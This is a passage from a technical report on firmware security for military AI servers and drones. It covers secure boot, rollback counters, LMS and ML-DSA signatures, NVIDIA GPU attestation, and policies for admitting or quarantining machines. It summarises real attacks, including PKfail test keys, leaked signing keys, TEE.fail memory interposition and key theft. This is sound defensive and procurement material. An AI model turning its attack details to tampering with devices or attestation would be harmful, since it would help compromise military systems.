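Hasan's proposed fix, FAARM, loads the firmware through the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm chip. The monitor computes the image's hash, checks the vendor's signature and requires a version number higher than the last one it accepted. It then writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory, locks that memory and stores the new version number. In tests, FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 to load an old version. The whole procedure took 1.56 milliseconds on average.

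Hasan ran these tests in software emulation on a cloud service, without a Mali chip. They are reasonable evidence that the logic rejects bad images, but not that a real board can lock the memory. The version rule is also flawed because it requires each image's version to be greater than the stored number. If the monitor accepts version 7 and stores that number, it will reject version 7 at the next restart, so the GPU can start only once with each version. The rule should be "greater than or equal to", and an acceptance test should restart the device at least twice.

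The same folder usually holds firmware for radios, cameras and other chips. Only some of those chips check signatures themselves, so the supplier of a drone's computer should list every file in the folder and name what checks it.

### Vendor keys and the owner's keys

An armed force can install its own keys at some stages of start-up but not at others.

| Code | Usual key holder | Can the owner substitute its own key? |
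|---|---|---|
| First block of UEFI code | Server maker | No, once the maker has set the fuses |
| Operating system's loader | Server maker and Microsoft | Yes, in UEFI's key lists |
| Kernel and its drivers | Supplier of the operating system | Yes |
| NVIDIA GPU firmware | NVIDIA | No |
| Mali microcontroller firmware | Nobody, in the systems Hasan describes | Only if the board maker adds a check |

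To control which loaders run, the owner replaces the platform key, UEFI's top-level key, and signs its own list of allowed software. The server then refuses Microsoft-signed loaders that the owner has not approved, including the flawed ones BlackLotus relied on, so the owner does not have to wait for the industry to block them.

An owner that uses its own keys must run a signing service for as long as it keeps the machines, with protected hardware, trained staff and a spare key. Network cards and GPUs often carry start-up drivers that Microsoft signed, and a server may fail to start properly if the owner removes Microsoft's certificate without approving those drivers separately. The added control is probably worth this work for a command-post server with a fixed configuration, but a unit with three laptops would be better off with the vendor's keys.

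Below the loader the vendor stays in control, which also gives it, and its government, leverage over the owner.

### Test keys, leaked keys and expired certificates

A buyer should inspect a machine's keys, because vendors have handled them badly. In July 2024 Binarly disclosed that computer makers had shipped products with sample platform keys from AMI, a failure it called PKfail. Some of the certificates had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. The private half of one key had leaked onto a public code-sharing site, protected by a four-character password. Binarly found that key in more than 200 models from makers that included Dell, Intel and Supermicro. Anyone with the private half and administrator access to one of those machines could approve their own boot software. Two months later, 791 of 10,095 firmware images submitted to Binarly's free scanner contained test keys. An inspector can find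 such keys in minutes by listing the certificates on the machine.

The keys stolen from Micro-Star International in 2023 were genuine, so inspection would not have caught the theft. Binarly counted firmware signing keys for 57 of the company's products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Losing the Boot Guard keys is worse because their hashes are in fuses, which the maker cannot rewrite in machines it has already sold. A specification can limit the damage by requiring room for a second key and a fuse that permanently disables the first.

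The main Microsoft certificates behind Secure Boot, issued in 2011, expired in 2026, two in June and one in October. Machines kept working because UEFI generally does not enforce the expiry date when it checks a loader. But Microsoft has moved to certificates from 2023 for new loaders and new entries in the forbidden list. A server that holds only the 2011 certificates will reject a loader signed only under the new ones, and it will not receive later additions to the forbidden list. A replacement network card with a newly signed start-up driver could also fail.

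NVIDIA's July 2026 key update for the B200 helps with this problem, but technicians have to install it before any loader that depends on it.

### A minimum version that blocks attackers and strands owners

Rollback protection usually relies on a counter inside the device. Each signed image contains a security number *v*, and the device stores a minimum *c*. It runs an image only if

*v* ≥ *c*

and after a successful start it can raise *c* to *v*.

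Suppose a drone's computer has *c* = 3 and runs image A, with *v* = 3. Researchers find a flaw in A, and the vendor issues image B with *v* = 4. The drone installs B, starts it and raises *c* to 4. An intruder now tries to reinstall A to exploit the flaw. A's signature is still valid, but the device refuses the image because its *v* of 3 is less than the new *c* of 4.

Two weeks later, the crew discovers that B makes the camera fail in severe cold. The maintenance laptop still has A, which worked, but the drone rejects it, just as it did when the intruder tried to load it. The drone stays on the ground until the vendor signs a new image with the old camera code, the security fix and a *v* of at least 4. If the vendor no longer supports the product, it may never produce that image.

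Spare parts can cause the same problem. If a replacement board arrives from the factory with *c* = 5, it cannot run the fleet's approved image B. The supplier should state each delivered board's counter value, and the programme should reject spares whose counter is above the approved baseline.

The most dangerous case involves the recovery copy, a second image that many devices keep to start from if the main one becomes corrupt. If that copy is still A when *c* rises to 4, the device has no usable recovery image. The update procedure must replace the recovery copy before it raises the counter.

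A buyer can reduce these risks by requiring the vendor to keep the security number separate from the ordinary version number and to raise it only for security fixes. Raising the counter should require a separate command, which the programme gives after a trial period. During the trial the crew can go back to A, but an attacker can also reinstall it, so the trial should be short if someone is already exploiting the flaw. The vendor could also offer a signed exception that lets one named device load one old image.

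Some chips burn a fuse each time the counter increases, so the counter can run out. With 32 fuses and four security releases a year, it would last eight years. A programme that expects to keep a vehicle for twenty years should ask for the counter's limit before buying.

### Recovery after a failed check

If a device rejects bad firmware and then stops, it is protected from that firmware, but its crew can't use it. An intruder who only wants to disable a server would have succeeded. NIST Special Publication 800-193 (Regenscheid) therefore recommends protection against unauthorised changes, detection of changes that get through, and quick, secure recovery.

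Suppliers can claim different levels of compliance with SP 800-193. AMI, which makes start-up firmware, summarises them. A platform is "Protected" if all its critical devices resist unauthorised changes, but it may not be able to recover fully. It is "Recoverable" if all of them can detect corruption and recover from it, and "Resilient" if they meet all the guidelines. A supplier that writes only "compliant with SP 800-193" may mean Protected, which could leave a ship at sea with a dead server. The specification should require Resilient and list the critical devices by name, including GPUs.

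*Signed Recovery* shows how the scheme works with EDK II, an open-source code base for UEFI firmware. Signed updates and Intel's BIOS Guard protect the firmware, while Boot Guard and the check of the later UEFI code detect changes. If a check fails, recovery code verifies the signature on a replacement image before using it. The recovery code and its list of accepted signatures are initially stored in flash memory, so an intruder who can rewrite all of it could damage them too. At least one copy needs to be stored where the running system cannot write.

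To test recovery, the inspector disconnects a spare machine from the network, damages the main image and times how long the machine takes to return to service. The inspector then damages the recovery copy as well and follows the supplier's repair instructions, using only equipment a field unit would have. Sarvepalli warns that even a routine update can corrupt the flash and leave a device unable to start, so crews may need this procedure even if no one has attacked the device.

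A specification for vehicles also needs to say what happens if a check fails in motion, because secure boot checks code at start-up and a drone's computer may restart in flight. If the AI computer fails its check in the air, it should stay off while a separate flight controller brings the aircraft home. If one computer did both jobs, a corrupt file would stop it from restarting and the drone would crash.

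### Signatures that have to outlast quantum computers

Most firmware signatures use RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret signing key from the public key, and whoever controlled the computer could then sign firmware that every device that trusts that key would accept. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) calls this threat "Trust Now, Forge Later".

The NSA's answer is a list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) gives the dates for national security systems, each of which allows for stated exceptions:

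| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New acquisitions must comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 31 December 2030 | Owners must have phased out equipment that cannot support it |
| 31 December 2031 | Systems must use its algorithms |

The root of trust is the most urgent part to make quantum-resistant because it is hard to change later. In the March 2026 slides *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's work on CNSA 2.0, writes that new hardware must at least be upgradable to full quantum resistance, which probably requires a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust. A server bought in 2027 with only an elliptic-curve check in its root of trust could therefore need replacing by the end of 2030.

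The NSA repeated the warning on 2 December 2026. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the new advisory tells owners to identify which of their equipment they cannot patch. Some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*.

For firmware signatures, the NSA allows LMS and XMSS, which are built from hashes, and ML-DSA-87, which relies on mathematical structures called lattices. It excludes several other standard post-quantum schemes, including SLH-DSA and the multi-tree versions of LMS and XMSS, so a supplier's claim of "post-quantum secure boot" does not show that the product uses an allowed scheme.

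In the week of the advisory, Anthropic published AI-generated research that weakens the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA, although it does not break the standard in practice. Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. According to Deutscher (2026), in *NSA urges faster post-quantum cryptography rollouts amid AI advances*, one of the papers contains a faster method for lattice problems than any that people had developed. US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. Still, a key burned into a chip for twenty years should rest on the most conservative assumption available, which favours LMS over ML-DSA because the security of LMS depends only on its hash function.

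### Why LMS signatures need counting

An LMS key is a large set of one-time keys. The signer arranges them as the leaves of a tree and hashes them together in pairs until a single hash remains, which is the core of the device's public key. A tree of height *h* has 2^*h* leaves, so a tree of height 10 allows at most 1,024 signatures.

Each leaf is safe to use only once. For a leaf that signs a single byte, the signer picks a secret value, hashes it 255 times and publishes the result. To sign the number 100, the signer releases the secret hashed 100 times. The device hashes this another 155 times and compares the result with the published value.

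Anyone can continue hashing, so a forger could turn a signature on a byte of 100 into one on 101. LMS prevents this with a signed checksum that falls as the byte rises, because nobody can hash backwards to reach the lower checksum. But if the signer uses the same leaf for two files, the forger can take the lower of the two signed values at each position, including the checksums. The forger may then be able to find a malicious file that those values are enough to sign.

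Restoring an ordinary backup can cause a signer to reuse leaves. Suppose a vendor backs up its signing module after 300 signatures, signs ten more releases and then loses the module. The restored backup starts again from 300, so the next ten signatures use the same leaves as those ten releases. The NSA tells signers to keep the count in hardware and to design backups so that they cannot repeat a leaf.

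The vendor also has to choose a tree height that provides enough leaves before it puts the public key in the device, because the NSA bans the multi-tree versions that would let it add trees later. A vendor that signs 20 images a month would use up 1,024 leaves in a little over four years. Twenty years would take 4,800 signatures, which a tree of height 15, with 32,768 leaves, easily covers.

An owner that adds its own signature faces the same limit on the number of signatures. If it signed each release separately for 500 drones, a height-10 tree would run out during the third release, so it should sign one file per release for the whole fleet. If the signer is a national security system, it must also use signing hardware validated by NIST's programme, and the NSA will not waive this requirement. ML-DSA-87 does not require the signer to track how many signatures it has made, and the NSA considers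 it reasonable for organisations that sign very often or from several sites.

### Debug ports and captured devices

Most boards have debug ports, connections through which an engineer can pause a processor and read or change its memory. An open port can let an attacker bypass every signature check, so the manufacturer should close these ports before delivery. If the manufacturer needs to reopen them for repairs, the device should require a signed permission valid only for its serial number, and should erase its secret keys before the ports open. If the whole product line shared one password, an adversary who learned it from one unit could open the ports on all of them.

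An adversary who captures a device has unlimited time to attack it and may eventually defeat secure boot. FAARM and the H100's protections are both designed on the assumption that nobody opens the chip. The programme should therefore plan for the loss of a device, so that losing one does not endanger the rest.

A drone that holds only a public key gives an enemy who captures it no way to sign firmware, but a cheaper design that checks firmware with a shared secret key would let the enemy forge updates for the fleet. The rollback counter should be inside the processor, because someone who holds the board can copy an external memory chip and later restore its old contents, including the counter. Secure boot does not hide the firmware or the model from someone who reads the storage directly, so both need encryption with a key unique to each device. A recovered drone should not return to service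 with its old boards, even if it starts normally.

### Requirements an inspector can test

The wording below suits an AI server, and the rows on firmware files and debug ports matter most for a drone's computer. The programme should run the destructive tests on a spare unit.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The root of trust checks the start-up code and the management controller's firmware before they run, and restores a good image after a failure | Change one byte of each image and restart |
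| UEFI runs only software on the owner's approved list | Offer a loader that Microsoft signed and the owner did not approve |
| The machine contains no test keys and holds the current certificates | List every certificate and compare with the approved list |
| Each GPU refuses altered firmware, and the server reports which GPU failed | Change one byte of the GPU firmware in the driver package |
| Every firmware file that the host loads has a named checker | Alter each file in turn and reload it |
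| The device accepts its current image at every start and refuses any image below its minimum | Restart twice, then offer an older signed image |
| Recovery works without a network and uses an image at or above the minimum | Disconnect the machine, raise the counter, damage the main image and restart |
| The root of trust checks an LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87 signature | Inspect the validation record, then offer an image with only an elliptic-curve signature |
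| Debug ports are closed, and a permission opens only one device | Connect a debugger, then try a permission issued for another serial number |

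## Specifying hardware attestation: what a device must prove before it runs a model

An inspector can show on a spare unit that secure boot refuses altered firmware, but not that the other 999 servers in a fleet still have secure boot switched on six months later. With attestation, the owner can check each machine remotely every time it starts. The owner can also keep the AI model encrypted and release the key only to machines whose attestation reports pass.

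A supplier can meet the requirement "the system shall support remote attestation" with a server that signs reports, even if nobody checks them. The specification has to name who checks the reports, what reference values they use, and what happens to a machine that fails.

### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document defines five main roles.

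| Role | What it does | For an army's AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Attester (the device) | Produces the signed report | Each GPU, the TPM and the roots of trust on the board |
| Verifier | Compares the report with reference values and signs a result | A service the army runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key server that unlocks the model |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can produce reliable reports | NVIDIA, through the device's certificate |
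| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good values | NVIDIA for genuine firmware, the programme for approved firmware |

One organisation can fill several roles. An army that uses NVIDIA's cloud service for attestation makes NVIDIA the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier. A single intrusion at NVIDIA, or a court order against it, could then affect all three roles.

RFC 9334 is informational and specifies no message format, so "compliant with RFC 9334" is not a testable claim. The contract should instead name the organisation in each role and whoever writes the policies that the verifier and the relying party apply, because the military judgement goes into those policies.

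A result can reach the relying party by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the device sends its report to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer. This suits a server on a stable network. In the passport model, the device gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it wherever it needs access. This suits a drone, because a verifier in the maintenance shelter can check it before launch, and the drone can then show the result to the control station that loads its mission. The result must expire, perhaps after twelve hours, because it describes the drone as it was in the shelter.

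The document also describes a watchdog that forces a device to restart if it stops receiving fresh results. On a server, this can defeat malware that blocks repairs, but on a flight computer it would let an enemy force a restart in the air by jamming the radio.

### How three start-up stages become one value

In measured boot, the TPM keeps the start-up record in registers, which return to zero when the machine restarts. The hash of each stage is its measurement, and the TPM adds it by the rule

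new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

With measurements *m*₁ for the UEFI code, *m*₂ for the operating system's loader and *m*₃ for the kernel, this gives

*r*₁ = H(0 ‖ *m*₁)
*r*₂ = H(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂)
*r*₃ = H(*r*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

Real values are 64 or 96 characters long. A reader can follow the steps by hand by replacing H with a toy rule that multiplies the old register by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits.

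| Stage | Measurement | Register with the approved loader | Register with an altered loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | None | 000 | 000 |
| UEFI code | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Loader | 275 (276 if altered) | 047 | 048 |
| Kernel | 638 | 095 | 126 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value differs because each step uses the result of the one before. Running the approved kernel before the approved loader would give 985.

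The altered loader cannot undo its own measurement, because the UEFI code took it before the loader ran, but it could conceal the change by reporting a false measurement of the kernel. Under the toy rule, a false kernel measurement of 607 would bring the register back to 095. With a real hash function, nobody has a practical way to find such a number.

The verifier can tell from 126 that something changed, but not which stage, so the machine also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the sums to check that they produce the signed register value, which they won't if an intruder has edited the log. A buyer should require the log so that a technician can find the stage that changed.

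Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM relies on another component to send it measurements, so an attacker who controls the first code to run on the device could send it the approved values.

### The challenge, the certificate and the signed report

An intruder could save a good report on Monday, replace the firmware on Wednesday and send Monday's report again on Friday. To prevent this, the verifier starts each check with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once:

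1. The verifier sends the nonce to the device.
2. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements, using a key that its other software cannot read.
3. It returns the signed report and a chain of certificates, which link its key to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks that the chain ends at a root certificate it already holds, and that nobody has revoked any certificate in it.
5. It checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with its reference values.
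6. It signs a result for the relying party.

Some products make step 1 optional. On one unit in its GB200 systems, NVIDIA lets the caller leave out the nonce, and the management controller then generates one itself. When that happens, the verifier can't tell when the device signed the report. The specification should require the verifier to choose the nonce.

A fresh nonce shows only that the signature is recent. A server that has been running for 60 days can still sign a list of what it loaded 60 days ago. The programme has to restart the machine if it wants recent measurements before an operation.

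The certificate shows that the hardware is genuine but not that it belongs to the force, since an adversary can also buy genuine GPUs. Birkholz and colleagues suggest two remedies. The verifier can hold a list of individual devices' keys. Technicians could record these at delivery, when they check the platform certificate. Alternatively, the owner can act as its own endorser and issue a certificate to each of its devices, which is easier to manage when there are thousands.

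An eavesdropper can also learn from attestation reports which machines run weak firmware. The programme should encrypt the reports in transit and protect the list of reference values as carefully as other details of the system's defences.

### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

Gu and colleagues describe the H100's chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. Because an attacker may control the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate the driver supplies and uses its own copy. It then checks through an NVIDIA service whether each certificate is still valid.

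The report contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. For each version, the verifier fetches a reference integrity manifest (RIM), an NVIDIA-signed file of accepted measurements. Attestation fails if any measurement doesn't match. If they all match, the user can set the GPU to accept protected work.

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service does the whole comparison in NVIDIA's cloud and returns a signed token that other systems can check. NVIDIA collects the GPU's unique identity and the caller's IP address. Those records could show how many GPUs an armed force runs, when they restart and which networks they use. An armed force can also lose access to the services for administrative reasons, since NVIDIA announced that from August 2025 customers would need access keys tied to an account.

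A force can compare the values on its own machines instead, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that this option still calls NVIDIA's services for manifests and revocation checks. Intel offers a verifier that can also check NVIDIA GPUs locally, but it too takes its manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA.

A manifest shows that firmware is authentic, but not that the programme has authorised it. If a technician installs a driver newer than the approved one, the GPU still passes, because NVIDIA has published a manifest for that driver too. The verifier must therefore also check that the version is in the approved baseline.

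NVIDIA can also revoke a manifest. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says the driver or firmware is then "no longer usable" and users must switch to another version. The revocation may be justified, but a verifier that applied it automatically could lock an army's whole fleet out of its own models overnight. A military verifier should instead raise an urgent alarm, and the programme should decide how long the old version may stay in service.

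### The rest of the server: SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

GPUs are only part of a server, and a verifier should not need a different method for every maker's components. The industry group DMTF publishes the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a common set of messages that a controller inside the server can use to request a component's certificates, send it a nonce and receive signed measurements.

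NVIDIA, for example, lists five external roots of trust for the GB200 system's switch tray, which carries data between GPUs. They cover the management controller, the start-up code, a reprogrammable logic chip and two switch chips. Each one measures both stored copies of its component's firmware, so the verifier can also spot an old or altered recovery copy. The management controller gathers the five reports and passes them on. A TPM measures the operating system's loaders and some UEFI settings, but the management controller does not provide its report, so the verifier needs a second network connection to get it.

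A compromised management controller could not forge these reports, because it does not hold the signing keys, but it could leave one out. The verifier should therefore have a list of expected components and treat a missing report as a failure.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also lists network cards from the ConnectX-7 onwards as supporting SPDM. But a server can pass every available check even if nothing has measured the firmware in its power supplies. The supplier should provide a table that lists each piece of firmware and the part that measures it, or states that nothing does.

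Small devices may have no room for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from the Trusted Computing Group, needs only a secret inside the chip and a little fixed code. At start-up that code computes

new secret = H(device secret ‖ hash of the first firmware)

and then hides the device secret until the next restart. The firmware derives its signing key from the new secret. If an intruder changes the first firmware, the new secret changes, so the device can no longer sign with the old key. NVIDIA's GPUs work in a similar way, since Gu and colleagues found that the attestation key depends on both a fused secret and firmware measurements.

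A legitimate update also changes the attestation key. The device's permanent identity key must then sign a certificate for the new key, and the verifier must accept that certificate. A verifier that stores only the old attestation key will reject every successfully updated device, so the programme should test that the verifier accepts the new certificate before updating a fleet.

Caliptra applies DICE inside large data centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, and chip makers can build its open-source circuit design and firmware into their own products. Outside experts can look for flaws in the design, which they cannot do with the closed code in a current GPU. However, they cannot confirm from the design that a particular chip contains the same circuit. A supplier that advertises Caliptra should state the version, because version 2 added quantum-resistant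 signatures.

The choice of signature algorithm matters for long-lived equipment. The GB200 tray signs its reports with elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker with a quantum computer could work out a device's private identity key from its certificate and impersonate the device, though they would gain little by forging old reports. LMS is the conservative choice for signing firmware, but it is poorly suited to attestation because each signature uses up a one-time key. A device that signed a report every hour would use up 1,024 keys in six weeks. ML-DSA-87 does not limit the number of reports a device can sign in this way.

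### Admit, quarantine or refuse

Attestation results need not be a bare pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate entries for the overall result, the manifests and the state of the certificates. A policy can therefore treat a late revocation check differently from a forged signature. This version would suit a command-post network:

| Finding | Decision | Who may override |
|---|---|---|
| Every expected report arrives and matches the approved baseline | Admit: release the model key | No override needed |
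| No reply, or the verifier is unreachable | Retry twice, then quarantine | Duty officer, for a machine that passed within the past day |
| Genuine firmware that is not in the baseline | Quarantine: no model key, and network access only for repair | Programme manager, for named machines and a fixed period |
| Mismatch with no known cause | Quarantine and preserve the evidence | Authorising official or a named deputy, with a second person |
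| Bad signature, revoked device certificate or unknown device | Refuse and disconnect | Nobody, until specialists have examined the hardware |

A commander under attack may reasonably prefer a server with the wrong switch firmware to no server at all. The policy should provide for overrides in advance, or staff will find their own way around the check. Each override should name the machine, the reason and an expiry time, and go into a log that the person who ordered it cannot edit. The operator affected by the outage should not be able to approve an override alone. An override can also be partial, allowing the server to run a model that translates documents but not one that proposes targets.

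The decision takes effect only if the key server enforces it. In an NVIDIA reference design, the model's developer delivers the model encrypted and keeps control of the weights on the customer's premises. If the developer also runs the key server, it decides whether an army's machine may run the model, so the army should run the key server itself. It can do this by installing Trustee, a verifier and key server, but in the setup NVIDIA documents, Trustee sends its GPU evidence to NVIDIA's cloud. The army would have to change that setting.

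Before accepting the system, an inspector should check that the key server withholds a test key whenever attestation should fail. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes tests with an altered software image, a GPU outside its protected mode and expired reference data. The inspector can add tests with an old nonce in a report, a genuine GPU the force does not own, and a server with one component's report missing.

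### Eight alarms a day

Most attestation failures will be harmless. On some H100-generation GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off part of it. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than 550.127.05 treated healthy repaired GPUs as failures. NVIDIA told customers to install a newer driver and show its advisory to their security teams.

An intruder's changes could be mistaken for the effects of this repair, so before closing the alarm, a technician should confirm from the service record that this particular GPU was repaired. The suggested fix also changes the approved baseline, so it needs separate testing and approval.

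Suppose a force has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and on any day 0.1 per cent of the GPUs fail for harmless reasons:

1,000 × 8 × 0.001 = 8 GPU alarms a day

Eight alarms a day add up to 2,920 a year. Each day's alarms will usually occur in eight different servers, so if the policy quarantines the whole server, 64 GPUs stop work each day. If each investigation lasts three days, about 24 servers are out of use at any time. If each alarm takes two hours of work, the force needs two people to handle alarms full-time.

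If an intruder altered one GPU a year, only one of the 2,921 alarms the staff saw that year would be real. After a few months they would probably approve overrides by habit, including the override for the altered GPU.

The 0.1 per cent rate is an assumption, and a programme should measure its own in trials. The verifier can lower the rate without loosening the check by retrying after timeouts, matching failures against a list of confirmed repairs, and quarantining a single GPU where the model can run on the other seven.

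A pattern of alarms is more informative than a single alarm. A site with 50 of these servers should average 0.4 alarms a day. If the failures are independent, five in one day would happen by chance about once in 45 years. The most likely cause of such a cluster is a botched update, but an investigator should check the servers the same day.

### Attestation on a closed network

A verifier inside a closed network needs local copies of manifests and revocation data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, software that stores both, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. The company's September 2026 terms require a paid licence for commercial use and let NVIDIA or an independent auditor inspect records of that use. A classified site should settle who may see those records before it signs.

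Bringing in reference values could work like this:

1. On a connected machine, staff download the manifest for each approved version and check NVIDIA's signature.
2. They carry the files across on approved media and check the signatures again.
3. They install the firmware on a test machine and compare its measurements with the manifest.
4. Two people approve the values, and the verifier starts to use them.

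Step 3 can reveal a wrong or incomplete manifest before it locks out the fleet. It also lets the force record its own reference values. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its network cards in a format called CoRIM. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed that format as a draft in early 2026, so the verifier's software may need changes later.

Revocation data is harder to manage because it expires. A sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, and NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* stops using a stored response when it expires or sooner. With the ordinary settings, a closed network would need new revocation data delivered every day.

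Suppose a courier brings new data once a week and the journey takes a day. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate just after the download, the verifier will keep accepting it for eight days. The force has to decide how long a delay it can tolerate and set the verifier to match.

Someone who controls the deliveries could also keep supplying data from before a revocation. The verifier should refuse data older than the maximum age, which requires a clock that an intruder cannot set back. But a ship that misses a delivery should not lose all its models as soon as its data expires. A sensible rule would block new machines, let those that have already passed attestation keep running, and alert the commander.

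If a vehicle goes missing, the force's staff can remove its devices from the verifier's list within minutes, without waiting for NVIDIA.

The verifier is also a target, because whoever controls it can admit any machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a relying party, such as the key server, can require the verifier to attest to its own state before accepting the verifier's results. For the most sensitive models, the key server could require matching results from two verifiers run by different administrators.

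### What a genuine report can miss

A passing attestation report shows which firmware a device loaded. That firmware may still have flaws, and an intruder may have compromised it after it loaded. The report also doesn't show where the device is. Separate proposals for location checks cover that.

Gu and colleagues examined 1,588 types of command that pass between NVIDIA's driver and the H100, and found that the contents were encrypted but much of the accompanying information was not. An attacker who controlled the host could see which operations were under way and might repeat, reorder or drop commands. Attestation would not reveal this weakness, because a genuine GPU running approved firmware still passes.

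Attackers can also steal the key that signs the reports. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to record the encrypted traffic. The device cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers used the recordings to recover secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Weeks earlier, two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted older DDR4 memory.

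A thief with a processor's signing key can sign a false attestation report on another computer. Researchers used stolen processor keys to run AI work without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. They didn't need to break into the GPU, because its protection depends on the processor to establish trust in it.

AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considers physical attacks outside what the product defends against. SC Media reported that Intel does not plan one either. An adversary who captured a command vehicle would have the physical access these attacks require.

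If the verifier accepts only devices on the force's own list, it will reject a key taken from a server bought on the open market. But a key from a captured server will work until staff remove that server from the list, so the remaining defenses are custody of the servers and quick removal of any that are captured.

Better enclosures would help against tampering that nobody notices. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose casings that show signs of entry, or that disable the accelerator before an intruder can extract its keys. Their proposal was meant for international agreements on AI, but the engineering would suit a vehicle. A casing that disables the hardware needs careful trials first, because driving over rough ground could trigger it.

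### Watching the program while it runs

Researchers have begun to extend attestation beyond start-up. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) records the order in which parts of a program run and compares it with a map of the permitted routes. The researchers, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board of the kind used in robots. These boards lack the H100's confidential-computing hardware, so they cannot use the GPU attestation described above.

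Earlier research showed that malicious input can overflow a GPU program's memory and make it jump to the wrong instructions. The attack does not change the program's file, so a check at loading does not detect it. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced this attack, and WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump.

The design also covers model substitution. A robot may carry several approved models, and an attacker could make it run the wrong one, such as a model that reports "no obstacle" for most of what the camera sees. WarpGuard records which part of the main program launched which GPU program, and with what settings. In the prototype, a person still has to compare those records with the policy.

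WarpGuard's overhead is high. Eight common vision models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when it recorded each function, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded each small block of code. The researchers call the overhead moderate, which is fair for ResNet-50, an image classifier that still handled 82 images a second with function-level recording. The slowdown was worst for YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector and the closest of the eight to a drone's work. Block-level recording cut its speed from about 26 images a second to 0.22. Function-level recording would leave it between 4 and 14 images a second.

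WarpGuard also depends on the operating system and GPU drivers being uncompromised, and it does not cover attacks that change only data inside the GPU. It would therefore not detect a change to a model's weights in memory, such as the one Eclypsium demonstrated.

Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Processors have built-in hardware that can record a program's execution path with an overhead of under 5 per cent. NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent, so for now a buyer can ask for low-overhead runtime attestation of a GPU but cannot make it a condition of delivery.

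## Approving a firmware update: from the vendor's release to the fielded system

A verifier compares each machine with the approved baseline, so programmes have to decide whether to change that baseline for every vendor release. They make this decision more often than they did a year ago, because researchers using AI are finding far more flaws for vendors to fix. Most releases can wait for routine testing, but a few need to reach the fleet within days.

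### The standards behind the procedure

Engineers call this work configuration management. Its main industry standard, EIA-649, divides it into five functions: planning, identifying what a system consists of, controlling changes, recording the current state, and auditing real machines against the record. A companion standard, EIA-649-1, turns EIA-649's principles into requirements for defence contracts. Defence practice separates major changes from minor ones, which a supplier can often make without the government's prior approval. A supplier may consider a new fan setting minor, so the programme should state in advance that every firmware change is major.

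CM-2 in NIST's catalogue of controls requires an organisation to keep a current baseline and update it whenever it installs or upgrades a component, according to *Configuration Management* from FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Under CM-3, the organisation reviews each proposed change, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record, as CSF Tools' *CM-3* sets out. NIST's *CM-3 Configuration Change Control* adds optional measures that suit firmware, including a ban on any change before approval and a warning when a proposal has waited too long for a decision. Eclypsium counts 155 uses of the word "firmware" in the catalogue's fifth revision, against 16 in the third, but finds that device inventories often still leave firmware out.

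For small devices, the IETF's working group on Software Updates for the Internet of Things (SUIT) has designed a manifest, a signed file that accompanies the firmware. It identifies the device model, gives the image's hash and a sequence number, and lists the installation steps. The device checks the manifest before it installs anything. RFC 9124, the group's 2022 document on what manifests should contain, includes the case of an operator who wants each update to need its own approval as well as the maker's. A drone could therefore be configured to reject any release that lacks the programme's signature. The manifest format spent years as a draft, so a contract should name the version.

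NVIDIA's DGX servers do not use SUIT, so the programme has to enforce its approval by controlling the update files and the management controller's passwords.

### Ten steps, with an owner for each

| Step | Who decides | Record | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block automatic installation | Security engineer | Every channel that can deliver firmware, and how staff closed it | A spare machine updates itself |
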